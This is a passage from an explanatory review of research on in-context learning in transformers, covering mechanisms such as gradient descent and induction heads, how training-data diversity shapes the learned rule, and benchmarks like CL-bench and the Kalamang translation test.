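where W is the first weight matrix of the MLP, A(x) is the attention output for the query x alone and A(C, x) is its output with the context C. The change is a rank-1 matrix, meaning the product of one column of numbers and one row. It affects what the MLP does with inputs along the direction of A(x) and leaves inputs at right angles to it alone. Many changes to W would give the right output, and this is the smallest. Real blocks also have a connection that bypasses the attention and MLP layers, and for these the context also amounts to adding a fixed list of numbers to the output.

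Dherin and colleagues checked the result on a ten-layer transformer trained on linear regression. They ran it once with the context and once without the context but with altered weights, and the outputs agreed to about one part in a million.

This result is exact, but its generality limits what it can explain. It holds for any weights, including those of an untrained network. It also doesn't describe a computation the network carries out, since the network never calculates ΔW. The change depends on the query, so two questions about the same document generally correspond to different altered weights, and a single fixed change can only approximate the context's effect. The group built such approximations for a one-layer model by averaging over up to 100 queries, and they worked better on new queries as the number of queries increased.

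The paper also describes the changes from successive tokens as steps of gradient descent. Dherin and colleagues acknowledge that this follows from algebra, because any series of additions to a matrix can be written as gradient steps on a suitably chosen error. In their experiments with a transformer already trained on regression, the changes from the context pointed in much the same direction as those from actual gradient descent on the same examples, and reduced the error in a similar way. The algebra alone cannot explain this agreement, which presumably depends on training.

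### Trained transformers that do something else

Gradient descent is one of several ways to fit a line. In the doubling example, least squares (the method that minimises the total squared error) has a direct formula, which divides the sum of inputs times targets by the sum of squared inputs. This gives 10/5 = 2 for the first pair of examples and 40/20 = 2 for the second, so it avoids the step-size problem. But it requires division, and linear attention only multiplies and adds. Layer normalisation, a standard component that rescales a list of numbers by its own spread, can supply the division. *In-context learning of closed form solution to simple linear regression task* (2026) describes a solver of this kind and reports small trained transformers that mainly use it, along with another mechanism that improves the fit. A related paper, *In-context learning of solution to simple linear regression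 task* (2026), constructs a direct solver from masked linear attention, in which each position can use only earlier ones. Training can therefore produce different algorithms even on very simple problems, and similar answers don't show which one a model has.

*On Mesa-Optimization in Autoregressively Trained Transformers* (Zheng, Huang and colleagues, 2024) proves that whether training produces plain gradient descent depends partly on the data. The paper studies a one-layer linear transformer trained on sequences in which a hidden rule rotates each coordinate by a fixed angle at every step. If the coordinates of the first item are independent and average zero, training from suitable initial weights produces a network that performs exactly one step of gradient descent. Training does not produce this result if the first item is always a list of ones, and simulations suggest that the network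 then learns a modified gradient step that treats some directions differently from others.

Even when the network learns gradient descent, it may predict badly. Zheng and colleagues show that when the first item comes from a normal distribution (a bell curve) around zero, the prediction tends on average to one fifth of the right value, however long the context is. The cause is again the fixed step size. The right step size for a coordinate depends on how large the coordinate is, which varies between sequences. Large coordinates produce the largest squared errors in training, so the step size that minimises the average error is far too small for typical coordinates. The network learns the task if each sequence has only one nonzero coordinate and its size is always the same, because one step size then suits every sequence.

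Hill, Eyre and Creager (2025), in *Transformers Don't In-Context Learn Least Squares Regression*, tested whether larger models learn least squares in context. They trained transformers with the GPT-2 design on linear tasks with 20 input dimensions and up to 40 examples, using only inputs from a random 10-dimensional subspace. Then they tested the models on inputs from the other 10 dimensions and from the full space. Least squares works equally well in every direction, but the transformers could only do the task on inputs like those they had trained on. A similar restriction on the tasks' hidden weights gave similar results. Even on familiar inputs, with many examples, the transformers' errors were orders of magnitude larger than those of least squares.

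Hill and colleagues conclude that least squares, gradient descent and similar regression rules cannot explain what these models do. That seems right for the textbook versions, which have no preferred directions. It is less clear for gradient descent with learned adjustments, such as GD++. Training on half the dimensions does not push a network toward sensible adjustments for the other half, so a learned gradient step could fail in the same way. When the restriction applies to the hidden weights, the Bayesian account also predicts failure. An ideal learner would treat all tasks outside the training subspace as impossible, just as the learner trained on two kinds of coin ignores every other bias. The same assumption would let it solve a noise-free task from only 10 examples, where least squares needs 20.

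Other results are also evidence against the idea that transformers learn exact numerical algorithms. Liu, Grogan and colleagues found in *Can Transformers Solve Least Squares to High Precision?* that transformers' squared error stopped improving at about 10<sup>−5</sup>, nine orders of magnitude above the error of simple methods such as gradient descent. The models had trouble learning even element-by-element multiplication precisely. *Towards Learning High-Precision Least Squares Algorithms with Sequence Models* (2025) reports that a 12-layer transformer did badly when the targets came from an unfamiliar distribution, whereas gradient descent was robust to the change. These results are more consistent with a learned approximation that works well near the training data than with a general-purpose solver.

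### Large language models

The evidence that transformers learn in context by gradient descent comes from models that researchers trained on numbers or artificial classes, usually with the explicit aim of learning from examples. The position paper *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?* (Shen, Mishra and Khashabi, 2023; published at ICML 2024) argues that these results are weak evidence about models trained on text. Showing that some weights can carry out gradient descent, or that training on regression produces such weights, does not show that a language model has them.

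They raise several doubts about the construction. Its step size is divided by the number of examples, so the formula is undefined when there are none, and they see no explanation of how a language model would get this number. The construction also needs key and query matrices in which more than 99.99% of entries are zero, while LLaMA-7B, a language model with about 7 billion weights, has far fewer entries near zero. This second objection is not very strong. Von Oswald and colleagues had pointed out that only certain products of the matrices have to match, and a model could do the same calculation with few zeros if it represented its inputs in different coordinates. The calculation might also take place in only a few heads, which would hardly affect an average over whole layers.

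Gradient descent on a whole set of examples gives the same result whatever order they are listed in. Shen and colleagues gave LLaMA-7B eight examples from a news-classification task in ten different orders. Its output probabilities varied more across those orders than when they trained the model on the same examples with methods that can depend on order. This excludes a learned rule that ignores order, but not every form of gradient descent in the forward pass. In a stack of attention layers, each example can draw only on those before it. Von Oswald and colleagues had noted that such a stack departs from ordinary gradient descent, and this departure would make the result depend on order.

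The most direct test compared prompting with training. The group gave LLaMA-7B between one and eight examples in its prompt, then trained the model on the same examples by gradient descent and tested it without them in the prompt. They compared accuracy and the ten most probable next tokens. The most probable tokens differed more between the two methods than between two prompts with the same examples in different orders. Prompting was usually more accurate. After training on eight news examples, the model classified 42% of new items correctly. It needed 512 examples to reach 69%, which was comparable to prompting with far fewer.

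This is good evidence that prompting LLaMA-7B is not equivalent to training it on the prompt, but weaker evidence about whether some part of the network fits a temporary model of its own. The researchers also tried training only the value matrix of one middle or one deep layer, where earlier work suggested such a model might be, and again found a gap between prompting and training. But they could not search every part of the network, and they describe the equivalence as an open hypothesis.

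For language models trained on text, induction heads are the best-supported explanation of in-context learning, and their appearance coincides with improvement in it. Dherin and colleagues' result applies to models of any size but does not identify a learning rule. Nobody in this dispute has located a gradient-descent circuit in such a model, and the tests on LLaMA-7B used a much smaller and older model than current ones. Shen and colleagues suggest that the model may recognise a task it already knows and use that knowledge to answer, which would be another reason why a few examples in a prompt did so much better than training on them.

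## How the training data decides which rule forms

In the coin example, three sets of training coins gave three different best predictors, although nothing else about the learner changed. When researchers hold the architecture and optimiser fixed and change only the training set, real networks also learn different rules, though not always as the Bayesian argument predicts. Almost all the evidence comes from small models trained on artificial tasks, because researchers can count the tasks and calculate what each candidate rule would predict only in that setting.

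### Bursts, rare items and changing labels

In *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Chan, Santoro and colleagues (2022) asked which features of ordinary text lead to in-context learning. One candidate was burstiness, the tendency of items to appear in clusters. For example, a surname may be absent from a thousand pages and then occur twenty times in one chapter. Another was the large number of rare words, and a third was that many words change meaning with context.

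The group tested these ideas on Omniglot, a collection of 1,623 handwritten characters from many alphabets, with 20 drawings of each. Every training sequence contained eight images, each followed by its label, and then a ninth image that a 12-layer transformer had to label. Each character normally kept the same label throughout training, so the transformer could store the labels in its weights. In bursty sequences, the character in the ninth image also appeared three times among the first eight, so the transformer could instead find the label in the context. In the other sequences, the characters were chosen at random.

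Two tests then showed which method the network had learned. The first used two characters absent from training, with four examples of each and the arbitrary labels 0 and 1. The network could get the right label only from the context, and guessing would be right half the time. In the second test, the last image showed a familiar character that did not appear in the context, so the network could get the label only from its weights. Guessing would be right about once in 1,600 tries.

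A larger share of bursty sequences improved in-context learning and weakened in-weights learning. With 90% bursty sequences, raising the number of characters from 100 to 1,600 had the same effects, and rotating and mirroring the images to get 12,800 characters strengthened both effects further. In-context learning needed both burstiness and many characters. It also improved when each character had several possible labels, with only one used in any given sequence, and when the drawings of a character varied more. The last result surprised the group because varied drawings make the problem harder. The variation hampered in-weights learning more than in-context learning.

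Large language models are good at both kinds of learning, whereas these networks were good at only one. Chan and colleagues trained one network to do both by making some characters much more common than others. They made the frequency of the xth most common character proportional to 1/x<sup>α</sup>. When α was 0, all characters were equally common and the network learned only from context. More skew weakened in-context learning and strengthened in-weights learning of the ten most common characters. At α = 1, roughly the value for natural languages, the network did both well, though the best value may differ in other training set-ups. So the large number of rare characters promotes in-context learning here, and the skew adds a few common ones that are worth memorising.

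Chan and colleagues also trained recurrent networks, including LSTMs, on the same sequences, and none did better than chance on the in-context test. Yet Hochreiter and colleagues trained an LSTM that learned from context in their 2001 experiments, and Xie and colleagues found that an LSTM learned from context better than a transformer did. LSTMs can therefore acquire an inner learner, but training on Chan and colleagues' sequences did not produce one. Within the transformer family, even a very simple network seems to be enough. *The mechanistic basis of data dependence and abrupt learning* reproduces the effects of burstiness, many classes and skew in a minimal attention-only network.

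### How many tasks it takes

In Chan and colleagues' experiments, the network could not memorise a label for a character it had never seen. In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) used linear regression to study a harder question, whether a network that has memorised its training tasks can also learn new ones. Each task was a hidden list of eight weights, and the answer to an input of eight numbers was their weighted sum plus noise. The group drew M tasks from a normal distribution before training and trained the network only on those. Each sequence contained up to 16 examples of one task.

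Two ideal learners served as comparisons. The first, a memorising learner, takes the Bayesian average from the coin example over the M weight lists, so it is optimal for the training data. The second, ridge regression, stores no list and instead fits new weights to the examples, with a slight pull toward zero. It is optimal when any weights from the normal distribution are possible.

The difference is easy to see with a single weight. Suppose the training tasks had only the weights 1 and 3, and the noise has variance 0.25. A new task has the weight 2.2, and its examples are the inputs 1 and 2 with the answers 2.2 and 4.4. The memorising learner gives each stored weight w a share proportional to

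exp(−[(2.2 − w)² + (4.4 − 2w)²] / (2 · 0.25))

The squared errors add up to 7.2 for w = 1 and 3.2 for w = 3, so the weight 3 gets more than 99.9% of the share and the estimate is 3.0. Ridge regression gives

(1 · 2.2 + 2 · 4.4) / (1² + 2² + 0.25) ≈ 2.1

which is close to the truth.

With up to about 64 training tasks, an eight-layer transformer performed like the memorising learner and did badly on new tasks. With more tasks it moved toward ridge regression, and with 32,768 it matched ridge regression on new tasks, while the memorising learner was still clearly worse. This goes against the simple Bayesian account, because the transformer's loss on its training tasks was higher than the memorising learner's would have been. It could solve new tasks only because it had not reached the optimum for its training data.

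Too little training does not explain this, because even at 32,768 tasks the network saw each one roughly 3,900 times. Raventós and colleagues also doubled and quadrupled the number of sequences per task, and found a threshold between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks. Extra sequences generally made the predictions more like the memorising learner's below that threshold, but made them more like those of ridge regression above it. A blurred memory could not explain the result either. The transformer still did better on new tasks even when the group gave the memorising learner a cloud of possible weights around each stored task, with the best possible amount of blur.

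The threshold also depended on the model's size and how it was trained. In a smaller transformer, the threshold was between 2,048 and 4,096 tasks, and adding layers or width raised it. Weight decay, a penalty that keeps weights small, lowered the threshold but also made predictions worse. The threshold roughly doubled each time the group doubled the number of input dimensions, from 8 to 16 and then to 32. This increase is modest because the space of possible tasks grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

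Kirsch, Harrison and colleagues had described a similar change in 2022, in *General-Purpose In-Context Learning by Meta-Learning Transformers*. They made many toy image-classification tasks from one data set by randomly transforming the images and shuffling the labels. Whether a transformer memorised its tasks or acquired a learning procedure that also works on unfamiliar tasks depended on the number of tasks and the size of the model. The memory available for the current sequence mattered more than the number of weights. Raventós and colleagues' regression problem allows a more precise test because the optimum for the training tasks is known exactly.

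### In-context learning that fades

The length of training also matters. Chan and colleagues had noticed that some of their networks first learned from context and later relied more on their weights. *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (2023) examines this change in transformers trained on artificial data for which both methods give correct answers. In-context learning appeared first, and in-weights learning later replaced it, across a range of model sizes and data sets. The training loss fell throughout, so a developer who watched only the loss would not have seen that in-context learning was disappearing.

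The paper presents early evidence that the two methods rely on competing circuits, and suggests that L2 regularisation (a penalty on the squares of the weights) may help in-context learning last. *Differential learning kinetics govern the transition from memorization to generalization* (2024) seems to find the opposite effect. In its minimal model, a single number sets the strength of the attention that in-context learning needs. Without regularisation, this number keeps growing, ever more slowly, and in-context learning lasts. With a penalty on the number, in-context learning fades once the network has memorised enough of the data. By then, learning from context hardly reduces the loss, while the penalty keeps shrinking the number.

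The two results are compatible if the penalty's effect depends on which part of the network it applies to. The minimal model penalises only attention, whereas a penalty on every weight may also slow memorisation. *Differential learning kinetics govern the transition from memorization to generalization* notes that these effects are hard to separate in a full transformer.

### Four rules in one small transformer

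Thresholds and fading appear together in a study of very simple sequences. In *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026) at Princeton trained two-layer transformers on sequences from Markov chains, random processes in which the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current one. Each chain had ten states, so a 10-by-10 table of probabilities describes it completely. They drew K chains at random before training, and every training sequence came from one of these chains.

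A network can predict such sequences by counting what has happened in the context or by recognising which stored chain produced it. Either method can use single states or pairs of neighbouring states, which gives four rules. If the context is A B A B A B A, counting single states makes A the best guess for the next state, because A has occurred four times and B only three. Counting pairs favours B, because B has followed every earlier A.

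| Rule | What it uses from the context | What it predicts | New chains? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count single states | How often each state occurred | The same frequencies | Yes, roughly |
| Count pairs | What followed the current state before | The same frequencies | Yes, optimally |
| Recognise from single states | How often each state occurred | The stored chain's probabilities | No |
| Recognise from pairs | How often each pair occurred | The stored chain's probabilities | No |

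Recognition has an advantage on familiar chains, since it takes less context to identify a chain than to estimate its whole table of probabilities.

Every network began by counting single states. With few chains, it then recognised chains, first from single states and gradually from pairs. With more than about 94 chains, it switched abruptly to counting pairs. If the number of chains was below a second threshold, which the researchers estimate at about 7,000, the network could later drift from counting pairs to recognising chains and lose its ability to handle new ones. Above that threshold, they expect pair counting to last indefinitely.

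To find the circuits behind these rules, Gibson and colleagues replaced the signal on one internal connection at a time with its average and measured how much the predictions changed. Pair counting uses a statistical induction head, an induction head that averages over all its matches. Recognition from pairs uses a different circuit, which they call a task recognition head:

φ<sub>n</sub> = (1/n) Σ<sub>i</sub> λ(s<sub>i−1</sub>, s<sub>i</sub>)

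prediction = ψ(s<sub>n</sub>, φ<sub>n</sub>)

The first layer applies a function, λ, that turns each pair of neighbouring states into a list of numbers. Attention in the second layer averages these lists over the context to produce a summary called a task vector, φ<sub>n</sub>. The last MLP, ψ, combines the task vector with the current state, s<sub>n</sub>, and produces the stored probabilities. The function λ has to be nonlinear, because averaging a linear one would keep only the frequencies of single states and lose the information about pairs.

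Swapping summaries gives good evidence for this description. When the researchers inserted the summary from a chain B sequence while the network was reading chain A, the network predicted with B's probabilities. During training, the summaries of different chains also separated into clusters and came to contain nearly all the information needed to identify the chain.

The first threshold depends on whether memorisation or the induction head develops faster. Memorising takes longer when there are more chains, while the induction head takes about the same time to form regardless of their number. The circuit that gets ahead contributes more to the predictions and so receives more of the training signal, which holds the other back. Gibson and colleagues tested this explanation by changing how fast each circuit developed. Slowing the induction head's learning roughly doubled the threshold, and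 speeding up memorisation by giving the last MLP the identity of the chain raised it about tenfold.

Near this threshold, chance differences early in training can determine which inner learner a network acquires. The group trained 64 networks with K = 94, using the same architecture, optimiser and distribution of tasks but different random starting points. Some formed an induction head early, and others had still not formed one after 50,000 training steps.

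Sequence length also affects how long a network takes to move from counting single states to using an induction head. While it counts single states, small changes to its attention bring almost no improvement. Gibson and colleagues calculated that weak regularities in the sequences still push it toward an induction head. For example, a chain is slightly more likely than average to return to the state it was in two steps earlier. Once attention is strong enough, softmax amplifies the effect and the loss drops suddenly. In a simplified network trained with basic gradient descent, the time before this drop grows roughly as N / log N for sequences of length N. The calculation does not cover all the more sophisticated optimisers and position encodings in common use.

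The evidence for the second threshold is less direct, since no experiment can show that an ability lasts forever. The researchers measured how long a network took, after it started counting pairs, to reach a training loss that is impossible without memorising. This time grew in proportion to 1 / (7,000 − K)², where K is the number of chains, so it is four times as long for 5,250 chains as for 3,500. The formula puts the threshold at 7,000 chains. A separate extrapolation, from the share of chains that networks had memorised, gave about 5,000. Gibson and colleagues attribute the limit to the network's capacity. In a simplified version of the recognition circuit, removing one hidden layer from the last MLP cut the threshold by a factor of ten, while changes to the layers that encode pairs made little difference.

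The stripped-down circuit could also generalise. When it was trained on many chains and its summary could hold about 100 numbers (one for each entry in a chain's table), it came close to optimal pair counting without an induction head. Finding a task vector in a network therefore doesn't show that the network is only recalling stored tasks.

### A trade-off between fit and complexity

The thresholds and the fading may have a common explanation. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) treats a transformer's predictions as a mixture of those of a memorising predictor, which assumes that only the training tasks exist, and a generalising predictor, which assumes the whole distribution they came from. Each predictor's share depends on how well it fits the training data and how complex it is. The approach comes from rational analysis, a method in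 cognitive science that explains behaviour as the best possible under given limits.

The balance between the two predictors is

η = γ · N<sup>1−α</sup> · ΔL − ΔK

where N is the amount of training, ΔL is how much lower the memorising predictor's average loss is on the training tasks, and ΔK is the extra penalty for its complexity. The memorising predictor has the larger share when η is above zero. The numbers α and γ describe how quickly evidence from training builds up, and a third number, β, sets how steeply the penalty in ΔK rises with complexity. The group estimated complexity by compressing the code and data that each predictor needs. A memorising predictor has to store every task, so ΔK grows with the number of tasks.

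Early in training, N is small, so the penalty dominates and the simpler, generalising predictor has the larger share. The advantage in loss counts for more as training continues, until the memorising predictor has the larger share, which accounts for the fading. With more tasks, the penalty is larger and the advantage in loss is usually smaller, so the switch comes much later. If α were 0.5, doubling ΔK while halving ΔL would make the switch take 16 times as long. A researcher who stopped training before this later switch would see an apparent threshold in the number of tasks.

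Wurgaft and colleagues tested the formula on regression, a classification problem and a task in which the network had to estimate the proportions of coloured balls in an urn. For each setting, they fitted only the three numbers α, β and γ on some of the training runs, then predicted the transformers' outputs in other runs. The predictions matched very closely, and in regression the formula explained 97% of the variation on average. It also correctly predicted that the time to the switch would grow faster than in proportion to the number of tasks. Wider networks memorised more, and the fitted penalty for complexity was smaller for them.

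These results bear on a disagreement with Raventós and colleagues, who reported that above their threshold more training only brings a network closer to the generalising predictor. In the urn task, Wurgaft and colleagues found a slow drift toward memorising even with many tasks. Their formula does allow generalisation to last without limit if the two predictors become so similar that ΔL approaches zero. Gibson and colleagues put the lasting kind of generalisation down to limited capacity instead. Runs of finite length cannot easily distinguish these explanations from a switch that is just very slow. (Reddy is an author of both papers, so they are not fully independent.)

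The formula describes a network's outputs but not how training produces them. Using it also requires knowing the two candidate predictors in advance, and the group chose settings in which those two explain nearly all of the network's behavior. The Markov chains, with four rules, would be a harder test, because networks trained on the same number of chains for the same time can end up with different rules. A formula based only on N and the number of tasks cannot predict that difference.

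### Rare tasks and tasks outside the training range

So far, the new tasks came from the same distribution as the training tasks. A model in use may be given tasks far from typical, and then the shape of the training distribution matters as well as the number of tasks. *How Does the Pretraining Distribution Shape In-Context Learning?* (Azizian and Hasan, 2026) compares light-tailed distributions, in which extreme tasks almost never occur, with heavy-tailed ones, in which they occur now and then.

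Their first result extends the earlier point that an ideal learner pays for each task according to how rare it was in training. After T examples, the average error in identifying a task θ* is at most a constant times

log(1 / π(θ*)) / T

plus a term that hardly depends on the training distribution. Here π(θ*) is the density of training tasks around θ*. Consider a task with the value 10, when training tasks average 0 and have a variance of 1. The logarithm is about 51 for a normal distribution. For a Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom, a standard heavy-tailed choice, it is about 10, so far fewer examples should be enough to identify the task.

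The second result is that the bound on the gap between training error and error on new tasks is larger when the tasks have heavy tails, and also when the items in a sequence depend strongly on one another. A network sees only a finite number of training tasks, and with heavy tails a few extreme ones can make this sample unrepresentative. Heavy tails should therefore help on unusual tasks only if there are plenty of training tasks.

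Transformers trained on linear regression behaved this way. With an unlimited supply of training tasks, training on light-tailed task distributions gave the lowest error on tasks near the centre, and training on heavy-tailed ones gave the lowest error on distant tasks. With few training tasks, heavy tails lost their advantage on distant tasks. In another experiment, on random processes with long memory, cutting the number of training tasks from 5,000 to 500 tripled the error when past values had a strong influence, but barely changed it when their influence was weaker.

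Azizian and Hasan see their trade-off in the results of Chan and colleagues too, but those results match it only loosely. In Chan and colleagues' experiments, more skew in the frequencies of characters only weakened in-context learning, while the combination of in-context and in-weights learning peaked at a moderate skew. The first result also describes an ideal Bayesian learner, whereas the transformers of Raventós and colleagues did well on new tasks because they departed from that ideal.

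This departure matters most for tasks that training excluded. In *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025) trained transformers on linear tasks with ten weights each. Each task can be pictured as a point on a sphere, and training used only tasks from a cap around one pole. They varied the cap's size in steps of 15 degrees, where 180 degrees is the whole sphere, and tested the transformers on every part of the sphere.

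Networks trained on caps smaller than about 120 degrees did well only inside them, while those trained on larger caps did about equally well everywhere, even near the opposite pole. A Bayesian learner with the training tasks as its prior could not do this. The threshold stayed near 120 degrees when the researchers changed the number of dimensions or layers, and moved to about 135 degrees when they added noise. Generalising from a cap this large is less impressive than it may sound, since a 120-degree cap covers three quarters of an ordinary sphere and about 94% of one in ten dimensions. But networks trained on a 45-degree cap, which covers less than 1% of the ten-dimensional sphere, also generalised beyond it to some extent.

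Specialising also helped when the context held few examples. Networks trained on small caps then beat least squares on tasks inside those caps, because they had less to infer from the examples. Goddard and colleagues also varied the number of training tasks from 4 to 2,048 and found three outcomes. Networks trained on too few tasks did badly on all new tasks. Those trained on many tasks from a small cap could learn new tasks only within that cap, while those trained on many tasks from a large cap could learn tasks from the whole sphere.

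These findings seem to conflict with Hill and colleagues' results, in which transformers failed on tasks at right angles to the training tasks. Goddard and colleagues suggest that such tasks are too dissimilar from the training tasks, since the natural measure of similarity between linear tasks is zero for them. The experiments also differ because even a small cap contains tasks that vary in all ten dimensions, while Hill and colleagues' training tasks varied in only half of theirs. Goddard and colleagues also cite work in which transformers failed when the inputs came from a new distribution or when the kind of relation between inputs and answers changed.

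These thresholds are hard to apply to language models because, as Raventós and colleagues point out, it is unclear how to divide a body of text into tasks or measure its diversity. They suggest that language models may still be able to solve many tasks quite unlike their training text, since a moderate number of training tasks was enough in regression. Testing this requires experiments on language models.

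## How much large language models learn from a prompt and how much they recall

Researchers have to use behavioral tests to find out how well large language models learn new tasks. A model that does well on a task after a few examples may have learned it from them, or it may have used the context to identify a task already stored in its weights, which is called task recognition. Some experiments try to separate the two by changing the labels in familiar tasks, and others by using material that the model cannot have seen in training.

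### Changing the labels

Suppose a prompt contains film reviews, each followed by "positive" or "negative", and ends with a new review. A model could learn from the examples which reviews go with which word. It could also recognise the task as judging sentiment and ignore the labels. Both methods give the right answer when the labels are correct, but they give different answers when an experimenter changes the labels. The table shows how each method would label a new review that calls a film dull.

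| Labels in the examples | Recognition alone | Learning from the examples alone |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | "negative" | "negative" |
| Random | "negative" | A guess |
| Flipped, so that bad reviews are "positive" | "negative" | "positive" |
| Abstract, with "foo" for bad reviews and "bar" for good ones | A guess | "foo" |

In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) replaced the correct labels in the prompt's examples with random ones. On a range of classification and multiple-choice tasks, the accuracy of models up to the size of GPT-3 typically fell by no more than about five percentage points. The examples still helped, apparently because they showed the possible answers, the kind of text and the format. This suggested that the models were mostly recognising tasks rather than learning them from the examples.

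Jerry Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, found that how much a model learns from its prompt depends on its size. When they flipped the labels in the prompt's examples, so that positive reviews were marked "negative", small models mostly kept using the labels in their normal sense. The largest models, such as the biggest version of Google's PaLM, often followed the flipped examples instead. Larger models were also better at learning abstract labels, such as "foo" and "bar". Instruction tuning, or further training on following instructions, helped models learn abstract labels but made them less likely to follow flipped ones.

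In *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023) used random labels to measure how well models recognise a task and abstract labels to measure how well the same models learn one from the prompt. Larger models and more examples improved learning but did little to improve recognition, which small models could already do.

Accuracy can also miss some of what a model learns from a prompt. If random labels lower the probability of the right answer from 95% to 60%, the model's top answer stays the same. *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships But Is Not Conventional Learning* (Kossen, Gal and Rainforth, 2024) found that the probabilities models give to answers almost always depended on the labels in the prompt. Models could even learn to tell which researcher had written a private message, a task that could not have been in their training data. But many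 examples with flipped labels were not enough to fully overcome the models' preferences from training. When the labels changed partway through the prompt, later examples also had more influence than earlier ones.

Even with abstract labels, a model still does much of the task by recall. If it recognises that the reviews differ in sentiment, it only has to learn one bit of information from the examples, whether "foo" means good or bad. These four studies also tested models that are now several years old. The trend with size suggests that current models should learn unfamiliar labels more easily, but most newer tests instead measure whether a model can learn from a whole document.

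### A language from one grammar book

Tanzer, Suzgun and colleagues designed an early test of this kind, *A Benchmark for Learning to Translate a New Language from One Grammar Book* (2024). It uses Kalamang, a language of West Papua with fewer than 200 speakers. *Cartridges* (2025), a paper that reuses the test, describes the language as having virtually no web presence. The model gets a grammar book, a word list and 375 Kalamang sentences with English translations, and then has to translate new sentences.

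The best model in the original study scored 44.7 chrF when translating from Kalamang into English and 45.8 in the other direction. chrF runs from 0 to 100 and measures how many short strings of characters a translation shares with a reference translation. A person who had learned Kalamang from the same materials scored 51.6 and 57.0. The models could not have reached their scores by recall alone, but the scores do not show what the models learned from.

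A grammar book contains explanations of a language and example sentences with translations. *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language* (2024) separated the two, giving models either the example sentences or the rest of the book. Almost all the improvement in translation came from the example sentences. The models therefore learned new words and phrases from the prompt but made little use of the stated rules. Matching a new sentence to similar examples is closer to what an induction head does than to how a person uses a grammar book.

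Any test of this kind stops working if its materials enter the training data of later models. *SIEVE* (2026), a study of how to train models on instructions and documents, still uses the Kalamang test but prints no sample questions from it, mainly to prevent leaks.

### Learning from new documents

*CL-bench* (Dou, Zhang and colleagues, February 2026) is a much larger test, for which experts prepared 500 contexts and 1,899 tasks that depend on them. The experts invented some of the material, such as the legal system of a fictional country. They also altered real material, for example by changing scientific definitions, and took some from obscure or very recent sources. The contexts average about 10,000 tokens, or several thousand words.

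Each task has its own yes-or-no criteria, 16.6 on average, and a model solves the task only if GPT-5.1 judges that its answer meets all of them. To check for recall, the group also tested a model without the documents, and it solved less than 1% of the tasks. This is good evidence that the tasks need their documents, but weaker evidence that all the content is new, because a model that recalled most of it would still fail if it missed a single criterion that only the document explains.

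Even with the documents, the ten models solved only 17.2% of the tasks on average. GPT-5.1 did best with 23.7%, followed by Claude Opus 4.5 with 21.1%. GPT-5.2, though newer than GPT-5.1, solved 18.1%. Raising GPT-5.1's reasoning effort from low to high added only 2.5 percentage points. All the models did worse on longer inputs.

Scores had risen only a little by September. *Learning to Learn from Context* (AllSpark Team, 2026) reports top scores of 27.6% for Hy4-preview and 27.0% for Kimi-K3. Its comparison includes no models from OpenAI or Anthropic, so other current models may score higher. *CL-bench Life* (2026) is a companion test with 405 tasks based on everyday material such as messy group chats. The best model solved 19.3% of them in April, and Hy4-preview scored 21.5% in the AllSpark comparison.

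These scores depend heavily on the judge, so only scores from the same judge are worth comparing. *Shapley Context Pruning* (2026), a study of methods for shortening contexts, used GPT-5.4 as the judge on CL-bench and reported pass rates of about 2–7% for models given the full context. It suggests that GPT-5.4 may be a stricter judge. Dou and colleagues had found more than 90% agreement between GPT-5.1 and two other judges, but even occasional disagreements matter because a model that fails one criterion fails the whole task.

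### Near misses and real failures

A model can learn a good deal from a document and still score low on CL-bench. Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification*, found that GPT-5.1 solved 22.6% of the tasks but met 76% of the individual criteria. They separated criteria about content from criteria about local rules for an acceptable answer, such as a required format or a prescribed warning. For example, a document about event logs might require the exact flag "Sequence_Gap_Warning" whenever an event number is missing. A model that finds the gap but leaves out the flag would fail the task.

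At least 55% of the criteria concerned local rules and at least 23% concerned content, with the rest unclear. Among the 281 tasks that GPT-5.1 failed by a single criterion, three quarters of the missed criteria concerned local rules. These tasks are only about a fifth of the failures, so Zhong and colleagues seem too generous in concluding that most failures are near misses. Still, the near misses show that the scores measure thoroughness as well as learning.

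The group tested twelve existing methods for finding information in the document or checking answers, and none improved the score by more than one percentage point. They then had the model list the document's rules, draft an answer, check the draft against the list and repair it, which raised GPT-5.1's score from 22.6% to 28.1%. The gain depended on the rules themselves, since the model did worse with rules from other tasks than with no list, and general criticism of its draft didn't help. The model's own lists covered 94% of the rules the test checks. So GPT-5.1 could usually find the rules when asked to, but often didn't apply them all when asked only to do the task.

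Dou and colleagues' analysis of errors supports the same conclusion. Models with higher scores were less likely to ignore relevant parts of the context, but every model misused the context in at least 60% of its failures. In one task, a user asked for a drone delivery and demanded that the model skip safety checks using a function that isn't in the manual. Gemini 3 Pro correctly refused to use the function, but the alternative it wrote left out the airspace clearance request that the manual requires and the details of the user's delivery.

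### Training models to use a document

The AllSpark Team trained a model specifically to learn from documents. Their main problem was that a model can often answer questions about a public document from memory, so training on such questions would reward recall. They therefore had another model rewrite 3,515 public documents, changing names and numbers, renumbering the sections and shuffling the order of lists. In one check, a model answered questions about a well-known technical standard perfectly without seeing the document, but scored nearly zero when the questions were about the rewritten version, which it also hadn't seen.

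The team then tested every question with and without its document. They kept a question only if the answer met at least 60% of the criteria with the document and at most 30% without it, and the two scores differed by at least 40 percentage points. This removed about a third of the questions on the first pass. Unlike the all-or-nothing check in CL-bench, this test also detects partial recall. In a smaller comparison, with 3,000 questions in each training set, a model trained on filtered questions scored 19.2% on CL-bench, and one trained on unfiltered questions scored 17.8%.

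The full training set contained 9,625 questions with answers and reasoning from a much larger model, Qwen3.8-2.4T. Training on them raised the score of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a model with 35 billion weights, from 13.7% to 22.8%. Reinforcement learning (training that rewards successful outputs) then raised it to 24.6%, slightly above the larger model's 23.9%.

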